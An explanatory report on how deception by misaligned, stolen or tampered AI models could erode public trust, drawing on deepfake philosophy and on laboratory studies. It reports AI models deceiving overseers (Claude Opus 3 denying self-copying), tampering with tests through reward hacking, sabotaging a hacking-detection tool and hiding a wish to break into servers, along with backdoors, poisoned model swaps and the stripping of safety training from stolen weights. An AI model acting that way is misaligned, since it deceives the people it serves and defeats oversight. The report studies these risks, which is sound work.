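# Risks to public trust from deceptive information produced by misaligned or stolen AI models

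## What the risk is and how it would reach the public

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images or other data to produce similar material, such as answers, articles, pictures or computer code. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models and sell access to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to write, hundreds of millions of people now come across AI-generated content every day. Much of the public worry about AI and false information is about customers who ask these products for fakes. A narrower worry is about models that don't do what their developer wants, because training went wrong or because somebody stole or secretly altered them. People who discover or merely suspect that such a model misled them may stop relying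 on news, public bodies or AI companies, even where their reliance was justified.

### Misaligned, stolen and tampered models

A misaligned model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developer did not intend, which can happen without an attacker. A stolen model is one whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) somebody took without permission. A tampered model is one that somebody secretly altered to serve a party other than its developer or users.

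These categories can overlap, since a thief may well alter the copy, but theft and tampering do different damage. In *AI Integrity*, a report on the security of AI systems in US government, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use standard information security terms to describe theft as a breach of confidentiality and tampering as a breach of integrity. After a theft, the developer still has a sound original, and its customers get the same answers as before. A tampered model can run on the developer's own servers and reach customers under the developer's name. Tampering may not require a break-in, because an attacker can poison public web pages that a model later learns from.

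The weights matter because they store what a model can do and its habits of refusing certain requests. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and each weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers in response to the model's mistakes. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the architecture (the plan of the layers), which they might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND puts the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), which make about 750 words. At that price, a million words of propaganda would cost less than $7, though the figure is from 2024 and covers only computing.

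A developer restrains a model partly by training it to refuse and partly by screening requests and answers on its own servers, where it can also close an offender's account. The screening no longer applies once the model runs on someone else's machines. The new holder can also remove the trained refusals with further training, which changes the same numbers, called weights, that produce them. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Bengio and colleagues report that the safeguards on such models are easier to remove, that developers cannot recall a release, and that people can use the models where nobody monitors them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of released weights as irreversible. A thief holds the same kind of file as someone who downloads an open-weight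 model, so these findings should carry over to stolen models.

The term "stolen model" excludes two kinds of copying. The first is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce some of the other model's abilities without copying its weights. The second is leaked know-how, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques leaking through conversations, documents and visible screens. Such leaks help a rival build a model but do not give it a finished one.

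### Deception and error

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. A model meets this definition if it shows a regular pattern of behaviour that would count as deceptive in a human, whether or not it literally has beliefs or desires. Many false statements by models are errors rather than deception, as when a chatbot invents a journal article because it has no real one to cite.

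That leaves the line between deception and error somewhat blurred. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a model repeats common myths from its training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, because they see the model as imitating text rather than pursuing accuracy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue, goes further. It treats outputs as deceptive when they reliably mislead, even if the only cause is that the model has learned a wrong picture of the world.

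*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception more narrowly. A system deceives when it sends a signal that leads a person to form a false belief and act reasonably on it, and the action benefits the system. The paper gives three observable marks of deception: the false signal becomes more likely when it benefits the system, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the receiver does. The invented journal article would therefore count as deception if the model reliably produced such references wherever they won approval, but not if one happened to impress a user once. The formal version of the definition compares the receiver's belief with the system's own, so it still depends on what the system believes, which the definition was meant to avoid. The three marks avoid this problem because researchers can test for them without settling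 what a model believes.

The distinction between error and deception matters for trust, even though a misled reader ends up equally wrong either way. Better data and better-calibrated confidence can reduce error, but a deceptive source may adapt to the checks placed on it, so passing a test is weaker evidence that the source is sound. When a model is stolen, the aim to deceive usually comes from the thief, who uses the model as a tool. Park and colleagues distinguish this from deception that a model has learned, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

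### Four routes to the public

A misaligned model could reach the public most directly by deceiving its own users. Meta built CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and tried to train it to be largely honest. Park and colleagues found in its game records that it had promised to defend England after agreeing with Germany to attack. When another player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, CICERO said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Because *Diplomacy* rewards betrayal, these games are weak evidence of how a chat assistant would treat someone asking about a vaccine. The everyday counterpart is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. For example, an assistant might confirm an election rumour that a user already half believes.

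A misaligned agent, a model that can send messages or run programs, may also deceive people who never chose to use it. Park and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI in which GPT-4 got a stranger to solve an "I'm not a robot" test for it by claiming to be a person with a vision impairment. An agent may instead deceive its overseers. Bengio and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 to defend its goal at all costs and then, posing as managers, asked how a copy of it had ended up on another server. In its written reasoning, the model decided to be vague, and it then replied that it could not copy itself. Because the researchers had supplied the goal, the exchange shows that a model can deceive its overseers, but not how often one would. The public would never see such a conversation, but would be misled when a developer or regulator vouched in good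 faith for a model that had deceived its testers.

A thief could also run a stolen model to produce propaganda or fraud. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a phishing email (a message that tricks its reader into giving up information or access) that researchers generated with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from an AI-written profile of the target. It praises the recipient's recent paper on phishing detection, proposes a collaboration and includes a link. Someone with stolen weights could generate thousands of such emails with no company filtering or logging the requests. But the researchers produced this one without stealing anything, and a fraudster can already download an open-weight model. Theft therefore adds danger only to the extent that the stolen model is better at producing propaganda or fraud than the models the thief could use anyway.

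In the last route, an attacker alters a model and passes it off as genuine. Banerjee and Aarne describe a "model swap", in which an adversary separately trains a poisoned version and replaces the legitimate weights with it. Suppose a foreign ministry uses the model to summarise the overseas press. Officials see the usual name and screen, but the minister receives briefings that lean towards the attacker's interests, and the public then hears the same slant from its own government. The alteration might affect every answer, or it might be a backdoor that stays hidden until a chosen signal appears.

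### What can lose trust, and when that is harm

Public trust here means people's willingness to rely on a source or institution without checking each claim. Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust a machine at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including firms and government bodies. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because news outlets, ministries and AI companies all count as agents on her view.

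The kind of trust a compromised model damages depends on what people find out. People who learn that one video or phone call was fake may dismiss only that one, or they may start to doubt every video on the site or every call from the bank. An institution that relied on the model can lose trust even if none of its staff lied. The foreign ministry in the example above would have to explain months of slanted briefings. If a model turns out to have deceived its testers, the developer that released it and the regulator that accepted the tests both bear some responsibility. Chen and colleagues use the term "institutional erosion" for the loss of trust in science and governance as misleading outputs accumulate, and they point to fabricated research papers that can pass peer review. Bengio and colleagues say more cautiously that manipulative AI content could erode trust in information systems.

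Opinion polls tend to blur the difference between trust in a type of source and trust in a particular one. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, cites a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Respondents were judging each group as a whole. Someone may distrust journalists in general but believe her local paper, and O'Neill finds nothing unreasonable in that.

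O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is whether a source deserves reliance, whatever people think of it. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff and lost their savings. Some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine, which deserved their trust, and exposed children to measles. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill concludes, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She thinks the proper aim is to trust trustworthy sources and refuse trust to others.

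Harm arises when people keep believing a compromised source or stop believing a sound one. A fall in trust can therefore be appropriate. If an assistant has been deceiving its users, they are right to stop relying on it, and a campaign to win them back before anyone repairs the model would make matters worse. Trust can also fall while trustworthiness rises. O'Neill observes that polls showed declining trust during two or three decades of stricter accountability, partly, she thinks, because the new systems gave ordinary people little evidence they could use. A developer that starts publishing its failures might also lose trust even as it becomes more trustworthy.

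### The chain from a compromised model to lost trust

For the full path to operate, several things have to happen one after another, and different kinds of research bear on each.

| Link | What has to happen | Studies that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised model | Training goes wrong, or somebody steals or alters a model | Case reports; experiments that try to produce misalignment or plant hidden behaviour |
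| Deceptive output | The model misleads, on its own account or its holder's | Experiments on models; observation of systems in use |
| Exposure | The output reaches people outside the laboratory | Observation of platforms and AI services; surveys of who uses AI |
| Changed belief | People accept the falsehood | Experiments on people |
| Changed trust | People rely less, or more, on some source | Experiments that measure trust after exposure; repeated surveys |

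Writing falsehoods has become very cheap, but Bengio and colleagues note that distributing them often costs more. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their own services found little sign that people shared the content widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. Both findings depend on what investigators detect, and neither would include a slanted briefing or a private chat.

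People who read that thieves took a company's model, or that a chatbot lied to its testers, may also trust the company less without ever having seen or believed a deceptive output. Surveys would capture that loss of trust, but they can rarely separate it from declines with other causes. Experiments on people are much better at isolating a cause, but the ones that Bengio and colleagues tabulate mostly measure the effects of models that researchers set up to persuade or mislead. Their results fit a stolen model following a thief's instructions more closely than a misaligned model whose aims nobody chose.

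## Theory: why deception can lower trust in true information

People can stop trusting true information without ever having believed a false item, if they know that fakes exist and find them hard to spot. Legal scholars and philosophers developed this argument around 2020 for deepfakes, which are realistic video or audio recordings fabricated with machine learning. They were mostly reasoning about what might happen, so their work explains how trust could fall but can't show how much people have lost. Much of it applies equally to text from a misaligned or stolen model.

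### The liar's dividend

The best-known version of this argument comes from *Deep Fakes*, a survey by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) of the harms that fabricated recordings might do. Nearly all of those harms come from people believing a fake. The exception is the liar's dividend, which is what a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when the public knows that fakes exist. Suppose a genuine recording shows a politician taking a bribe. Thirty years ago he would have had to explain it. Once voters know that software can imitate his face and voice, he can claim that the recording is fake, and some of them will give him the benefit of the doubt.

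The liar's dividend grows as the public becomes better informed about deepfakes, because a campaign that teaches people to doubt video also makes them readier to doubt genuine video. Chesney and Citron expect the politician's supporters to be the most receptive to a false denial, since people already tend to accept what suits them and the possibility of a deepfake gives them an excuse to dismiss the video.

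The denial is weak evidence, because a guilty politician and an innocent one would both say the tape was fake. It works only if voters already think a fake is fairly likely and have no easy way to check. Sometimes people can check, as in 2018, when somebody altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution rather than a shooting target. Many people believed it, but Chesney and Citron note that the harm was limited because the original was already in wide circulation, journalists were following the story closely and the fakes were poor. A leaked recording of a private conversation, by contrast, has no earlier original to compare it with.

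The theft of a model could give its developer a similar excuse. If the theft were widely known and a user published a real conversation in which the developer's assistant gave dangerous advice about a vaccine, the developer could say that an altered copy wrote the advice. Outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. The same uncertainty could hurt an honest developer, which might be unable to convince the public that a thief's copy really was to blame.

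Chesney and Citron predicted the liar's dividend but did not establish how large it is. Researchers have since tested on real audiences whether false denials work.

### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that the damage would go well beyond a few politicians escaping blame. Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning what others tell them. Relying on testimony is reasonable partly because speakers who lie or talk carelessly risk their reputations. Recordings increase that risk, and Rini calls them an "epistemic backstop" because people can fall back on them when testimony fails.

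Recordings make testimony more reliable partly by correcting false testimony after the event. In 1974 President Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. He resigned within weeks. Rini thinks the deterrent effect of recordings matters more. A witness who suspects that a phone or security camera recorded the event has a reason to be accurate even if no recording turns up. When President Trump hinted in 2017 that he might have tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had fired, he reminded the public that Comey had a strong reason to tell the truth.

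Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", public disputes in which a recording seems to settle a question and somebody then plausibly calls it a deepfake. She imagines a tape from late in the 2020 election campaign on which Trump appears to collude with Russian intelligence. She says she would have seriously doubted it, even though she is no supporter of his, because so many people had a motive to fabricate one. After enough of these disputes, people would trust a recording no more than they trust whoever supplied it, and witnesses would have less reason to be careful about what they say.

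Two cases from 2018 give conflicting evidence on whether people will doubt genuine recordings. Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied harassing a reporter. When she released a recording, he said he could not tell whether the voice was his, since he heard his own voice only through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had a stroke and was out of sight for months before appearing in a video. Some opponents called the video machine-made, and Rini reports that the accusation contributed to a failed coup, although the video was probably genuine. Doubt about a genuine recording can therefore have serious consequences, though Gabon's tense politics also contributed to the coup attempt.

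An obvious objection is that photographs have been easy to fake for a long time and public life has carried on. Stalin's retouchers removed his former comrades from official pictures, and in 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle vouched for photographs of fairies that two girls had made with cardboard cut-outs. Rini offers four replies:

- Moving pictures and sound feel more like reality than still photographs do, so losing faith in them may be more of a shock.
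- A faker with machine learning can quickly produce a second recording to support the first. In 2016 Trump's campaign manager denied grabbing a reporter's arm, and journalists found two videos from different angles that showed him doing it. This was convincing because nobody could have faked both overnight.
- Machine learning makes it possible to flood the public with conflicting videos until people give up judging any of them.
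- Photographs may have survived Photoshop only because people could ask for a video of the same event.

The last reply is the most interesting because it would explain why earlier fakes did so little damage without implying that the next kind will be harmless. Rini told Axios in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), "We're falling down one ledge at a time," and she was not sure there was another ledge below video.

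Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, argues that the prediction is much too pessimistic, since recordings have always depended on social norms and the history of faked photographs offers real precedents for deepfakes. On this account, someone who trusts a news clip is trusting the people who filmed, checked and broadcast it, and fakes needn't destroy that trust. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, adds that technical quality alone does not determine whether people believe a fake.

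Photography shows that an easily faked medium can remain useful if people know who vouches for each item. But this is less reassuring when whoever vouches for an item relies on a compromised model. A broadcaster that checks its footage with a tampered model could vouch for a fake in good faith and mislead viewers who sensibly relied on its reputation to protect them from fakes.

### How fakes lower the value of a genuine video

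Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, states the loss in terms of information. He draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, for whom a signal carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the event's probability. One can measure this in bits:

information = log₂ (probability of the event given the signal ÷ probability of the event beforehand)

In a hypothetical country, 100 of the 1,000 ministers have taken bribes. Genuine videos surface of 50 of them, one each, and fakers produce one convincing video each of nine of the 900 innocent ministers. Anyone who sees one of these 59 videos should put the chance of guilt at about 85%, up from 10%, so the video provides about 3.1 bits of information about guilt. If fakers target 90 innocent ministers instead, the chance of guilt is about 36% and the video provides 1.8 bits. Viewers who can't tell real videos from fakes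 therefore learn less from the same 50 genuine videos.

*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares and Artiga, 2022), a reply to Fallis, accepts that deepfakes may make false positives more common but argues that the threat might be negligible. It compares videos with signals between animals. The bribery example shows how both sides could be right. If the number of fakes rises from one to two, the chance that a filmed minister is guilty falls only from 98% to 96%. So the size of the threat depends largely on how many convincing fakes viewers see, which can't be determined from the definition of information.

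Some philosophers think genuine videos could stop giving people knowledge even while fakes are rare. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* refers to a well-known puzzle in which a driver looks at a real barn in a district full of barn-like façades. His belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck, and many philosophers deny that he knows it. A viewer who happens to pick the genuine video among several fakes is in a similar position. Even a small risk of a fake might matter, since many philosophers would say that the holder of a lottery ticket doesn't know it will lose, although it almost certainly will. *Real Fakes* also argues that fakes can undermine a person's warrant for a true belief. These arguments concern what people are entitled to believe, and most viewers will never consider them, so they are little help in predicting how far trust will fall.

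Viewers respond to their own impression of how common fakes are. That impression can be badly wrong, for instance after a month of news stories about one stolen model. If people then trust genuine videos less than the actual number of fakes justifies, they miss information those videos could still have given them.

### What general suspicion costs

An invented example shows how large that loss can be. A reader sees 1,000 news items, 20 of them fake. At first she rejects 60% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine items. After reading an alarming report about AI deception, she becomes more suspicious of everything and rejects 80% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine items.

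| | Before the alarm | After the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes she believes | 8 | 4 |
| Fakes she rejects | 12 | 16 |
| Genuine items she believes | 931 | 784 |
| Genuine items she rejects | 49 | 196 |

Her suspicion helps her avoid believing four fakes, but it also leads her to reject 147 genuine items, or about 37 for each fake avoided. That might still be worthwhile if one of the four would have persuaded her to stop taking her heart medicine, but it probably isn't for ordinary political news.

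The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 500 of the 1,000 items were fake, the same change in her habits would help her avoid 100 fakes but make her lose 75 genuine items. The gains and losses are equal when about 43% of what she reads is fake. Below that share, she loses more genuine items than the number of fakes she avoids, though she might accept this if believing a fake does more harm than losing a genuine item.

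It also depends on how well she can recognise fakes. If the report had taught her to do this, she could have rejected more fakes without rejecting more genuine items. But the skill may be hard to teach. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the evidence, mentions research in which people told deepfakes from real videos no better than chance and overestimated their ability. Someone who cannot tell them apart can reject more deepfakes only by rejecting real videos at the same rate.

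Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls the two errors credulity (believing convincing fabrications) and cynicism (believing nothing). Institutions can avoid both by checking more, and he calls the extra work this requires an "epistemic tax". He cites a fraud in Hong Kong, where an employee authorised large transfers after a video meeting with fabricated versions of senior colleagues. To prevent this kind of fraud, a company has to confirm its meetings by some other means. Almost all of those meetings are genuine, and the company has to do the extra work even if its staff never meet another fake.

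### When many services share one model

Asking a second source is a sensible way to check a doubtful claim, but it works only if that source could have caught the first one's mistake. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a polling station has moved. She asks two independent sources, each of which is right 90% of the time whether or not it has moved, and both say it has.

A source like this is nine times as likely to answer yes when the station has moved as when it hasn't (90% against 10%), so a yes multiplies the odds that it has moved by nine. Two independent yeses multiply them by 81, giving odds of 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the two sources are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the second adds nothing and the odds stay at 9 to 1, or 90%. A user who doesn't know this will think the risk of error is about one in 82 when it is one in ten.

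More copies make the mistake worse. Ten independent sources that agreed would give odds of about 3.5 billion to 1, while ten copies of one source would still give 9 to 1.

Services built on one model are rarely exact copies, since each company adds its own instructions and may let the model search different websites. Suppose two services give the same answer half the time because they share a model, and judge independently otherwise. When they agree, the odds that they are right are about 16 to 1, so even partial sharing removes most of the benefit of a second opinion.

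All of this assumes that the model is right nine times in ten and that nobody has tampered with it. Someone who tampered with it might leave it accurate on almost everything but make it give one chosen answer about polling stations. It would then give that answer whether or not the station had moved, so the odds would stay even no matter how many services using the model agreed. Its good record on other questions would make the false answer more convincing.

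A search engine, a newspaper's chatbot and a council's helpline could all run on such a model under different names. People who checked one against another would find no disagreement that could alert them to the tampering. When the tampering was discovered, people would lose trust in all three at once, including in the correct answers they had given. They might also lose trust in services built on sound models, because most users don't know which model a service runs on.

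### AI swarms and the appearance of agreement

People also judge claims by how many others seem to accept them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI could cheaply create the false impression that many people accept a claim. They use "swarm" to mean a group of AI agents that run many online accounts and coordinate with one another. The agents could join existing communities, maintain convincing personalities, test which messages work and operate day and night. People could often detect older networks of automated accounts because the accounts posted the same text, but a swarm could write something different for each account.

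As with the copied models, the harm comes from sources that seem independent but aren't. If a stranger's opinion on a local question is right 60% of the time, it is weak evidence, but ten strangers who reached the same opinion separately would raise even odds to about 58 to 1. Ten accounts controlled by one operator provide at most one opinion's worth of evidence, and none if the operator chose the opinion without regard to the truth. A reader may have good reason to distrust each account and still find it hard to believe that all ten are wrong.

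A swarm could start a falsehood that people then spread themselves. Chesney and Citron describe "information cascades", in which people stop relying on what they know and pass on what they assume others have already checked. They cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, which found that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than accurate news, and that human users rather than automated accounts were responsible for the difference. A few dozen fabricated voices might be enough to start a cascade, though the study didn't test this.

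Exposing a swarm could also damage trust in genuine opinion. Residents who learn that accounts protesting against a new road were fake may ignore the next protest, even if their neighbours wrote every word, and a council that wants to build the road could encourage them to ignore it. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could fill the web with text that later models learn from, passing the fabricated agreement on to AI assistants. Their article, a forecast and a call for safeguards, makes a good case that swarms are feasible, but it doesn't establish that one has changed what a population believes.

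As with phishing emails, a stolen model would add to the danger mainly if it were noticeably better at passing for a person than existing open-weight models.

### Are the fears overblown?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown, mainly because demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already holds far more falsehood than anyone could read, yet most people see little of it because they get their news largely from mainstream sources. A small minority consumes most of it, often because it fits their politics or their distrust of institutions, and they can already find it easily. Improving its quality may make little difference, since a real photograph with a false caption is enough for someone who wants to believe it. Tailored messages still have to reach their intended readers, and in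 2023 there was little evidence that tailoring makes messages much more persuasive.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) apply similar reasoning to elections. They argue that voters' loyalties are settled and that voters hear from many competing sources, so it is hard to change large numbers of minds with or without AI.

This is a strong argument against predictions based only on how cheap fakes have become to make. The 20 fakes in the reader's 1,000 items are the ones she sees. If the number of fakes online doubles but she reads the same newspapers, she may still see 20. The argument also fits the finding by Bengio and colleagues that AI companies rarely saw content from influence operations on their services shared widely.

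Low consumption of misinformation is a weaker objection to the liar's dividend, which does not require exposure to fakes. Someone who has never seen a deepfake can hear about them on the evening news and then believe a politician who falsely claims that real evidence is fake. In that case the publicity causes the harm, and consuming little misinformation offers no protection.

Compromised assistants raise a separate difficulty because the demand argument describes content that people seek out or scroll past, such as posts and fringe websites. A person who asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe together wants a true answer, and some people now ask chatbots about the news in the same way. If the model is compromised, the false answer reaches her through a service she already uses, so no one has to attract her attention or make the answer spread. She need not be interested in misinformation,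 and she may have no other answer to compare with the false one.

Simon and Altay could reasonably answer that people don't believe everything an assistant tells them, and that they have friends, doctors and newspapers to correct it. How well these corrections work is an empirical question. The most useful case to study would be a popular assistant that began giving a particular false answer on a known date, whether through tampering or a faulty update. Researchers would need to survey its regular users, and similar people who use other assistants, before and after that date. If the false belief spread among ordinary users who had never sought out misinformation, but not in the comparison group, then low demand for misinformation does not protect the public from a compromised assistant. If it spread only among people already inclined to believe it, or hardly at all, the sceptics would be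 right about assistants too. Asking both groups how far they trust accurate news sources, before and after the fault became public, would show whether it had also lowered trust in those sources.

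## Experiments on models that deceive

Laboratory experiments can test whether faulty training or tampering produces a model that misleads people. Researchers usually set up conditions that make bad behaviour likely and measure what the model does. Their results are good evidence about what causes deception, but poor evidence about how often everyday assistants deceive their users. None of the experiments described here deceived members of the public who were using a model for their own purposes; the closest was one that paid about 40 people to compare sales pitches.

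### Models that learn to win over an audience

A company that uses AI to write advertisements has an obvious reason to train it on whatever sells. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether such training also makes a model less honest. They used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and gave each of them three writing jobs: a sales pitch based on an Amazon product description, a campaign statement based on a congressional candidate's biography, and a social media post based on a news article. The instructions for every job told the model to stay faithful to the source. The training then went as follows:

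1. The model wrote two versions of each text, reasoning about the job before each one.
2. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people, who each picked the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like.
3. El and Zou kept the version that most of these simulated people preferred and trained the model to reproduce it, along with the reasoning that led to it.
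4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people had said about the texts.

Nothing in these steps rewarded accuracy. The simulated shoppers compared two pitches and picked one, so an invented detail could help a pitch and carried no penalty. Before training, one model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After training on text feedback, the pitch included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description does not mention silicone. A post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, gave the death toll as 80, while the news article gave it as at least 78.

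El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new items for each task. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's posts 57.5% of the time. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time and its sales pitches 55.9%, while Qwen's pitches hardly improved, winning 50.5%.

To see how this affected honesty, they used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check each text for several faults. The table gives the percentage of texts in which GPT-4o found each fault, before training and after text feedback.

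| Job | What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Unfair or deceptive selling | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | Figures that are not in the source | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | Populist language | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Figures that are not in the source | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media | Encouragement of unsafe acts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

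The clearest result is that the number of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, a change too large to attribute to chance. Invented figures became less common in Llama's posts, but Llama had started with so many that it still produced more than Qwen. El and Zou call these additions disinformation, but their check would also flag unintentional errors and true figures that the model had learned elsewhere.

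The sales result is much weaker than it looks in the paper's abstract, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Those numbers come from two differently trained versions of Llama. The version trained without text feedback gained 6.3 points in sales and misrepresented products 5.7% more often. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback, and amounts to about three extra deceptive pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those runs it flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training. The abstract also combines election results from two models, Llama's gain in votes and Qwen's rise in disinformation.

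The falsehoods also probably contributed little to the models' success. Training added invented figures to about 3% of Qwen's posts. Even if every one of those posts won a contest it otherwise had a 50% chance of winning, this would account for only about 1.6 of the 7.5 points that Qwen gained. Most of the improvement must have come from livelier writing or something else harmless. In this experiment, dishonesty looks more like a side effect that nobody was checking for than the means to success that the phrase "Moloch's bargain" suggests. A company could therefore probably remove most of the falsehoods without losing many sales.

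El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different simulated audience. The original audience consisted of biographies, and the paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The new profiles gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in the city or the country. The trained models still won more often, and populist language and misrepresentation still rose, by 19% and 18% on average. But invented figures in campaign statements did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The rise in populist language is the most dependable of these findings because it occurred with both models, both audiences and both kinds of training, but populist language such as "take back" isn't necessarily deceptive.

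Only the test of Llama's sales pitches involved real people. Participants read pairs of pitches for 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is decent evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch is more appealing. It provides little evidence about deception, because at the rate in the table only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented anything. Participants also didn't buy any products, and El and Zou did not ask them what they believed.

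The paper acknowledges that real customers might recognize an invented claim and punish it, which could make training on real feedback less harmful. A shopper who receives a plastic watch case would probably complain. Someone who reads a wrong death toll probably won't, so this correction seems most likely to fail for news.

The experiment took little computing, about 75 hours of processor time for all the runs together. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company blocked the election job and allowed the other two, but it could not block a thief who had the weights.

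### How a narrow fault can spread

El and Zou looked for dishonesty in the tasks they had trained the models to do. A model can also learn a fault in one task and show it in unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this "emergent misalignment" in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o further on examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes.

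According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary (2026), the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a particular set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Its response to a request for its philosophical thoughts was that AI should enslave humanity, and its answers to other questions sometimes included harmful or violent advice. The same behavior appeared in other models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

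Researchers do not fully understand why this happens. Part of the explanation must be that a model has only one set of weights, so a change that makes insecure code more likely can also change its answers about philosophy. In the team's earlier preprint, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class learned to write it but did not turn nasty elsewhere. An assistant helping with a class is doing what the user wants, while one that slips a security hole into somebody's program is betraying them. So the model that did turn nasty may have been learning to act like an assistant that betrays people, which it could do in any context.

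*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, instead describes the change as an erosion of the model's existing safety training. Both accounts could be partly right. Erosion alone would not easily explain why asking for the code openly makes so much difference.

Most of the alarming answers in *Emergent Misalignment* are not deceptive, since a user whose assistant says that machines should enslave humanity can fairly easily tell that something is wrong. The insecure code is much closer to deception, because the user asks for a working program and gets one that looks fine. The paper also reports a result that is more worrying for public trust. The team trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a chosen trigger, and the model's broader misbehaviour also appeared only with that trigger, so a tester who did not know it would have found a normal assistant.

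The researchers chose both the bad examples and the questions that exposed the effect, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how even the same retrained model would behave in ordinary conversations. The experiment does show that a developer could accidentally cause misbehaviour well outside the area it was working on if enough bad material of one kind got into its training data.

### Reward hacking

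Betley and colleagues supplied the bad behaviour themselves, but a model can also discover it during training. Developers often train a model by giving it a task and rewarding it when it passes an automatic check. If the check is imperfect, the model may find a way to pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a programming model might interfere with the tests so that they pass whether or not its program works. Because this behaviour is rewarded, further training makes it more common. Chen and colleagues list badly specified rewards among the main sources of deception, along with imitation of deceptive text and goals that a model wrongly carries over to new situations.

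A model that cheats on a programming task already deceives its developer in a small way, because the developer receives a false report of success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked whether such cheating leads to larger deceptions. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training process that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

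The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It co-operated with fictional criminals, and when they gave it work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time. In one exchange about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to break into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. Unlike GPT-4o's answers about enslavement, that reply would have reassured anyone who read only the final text.

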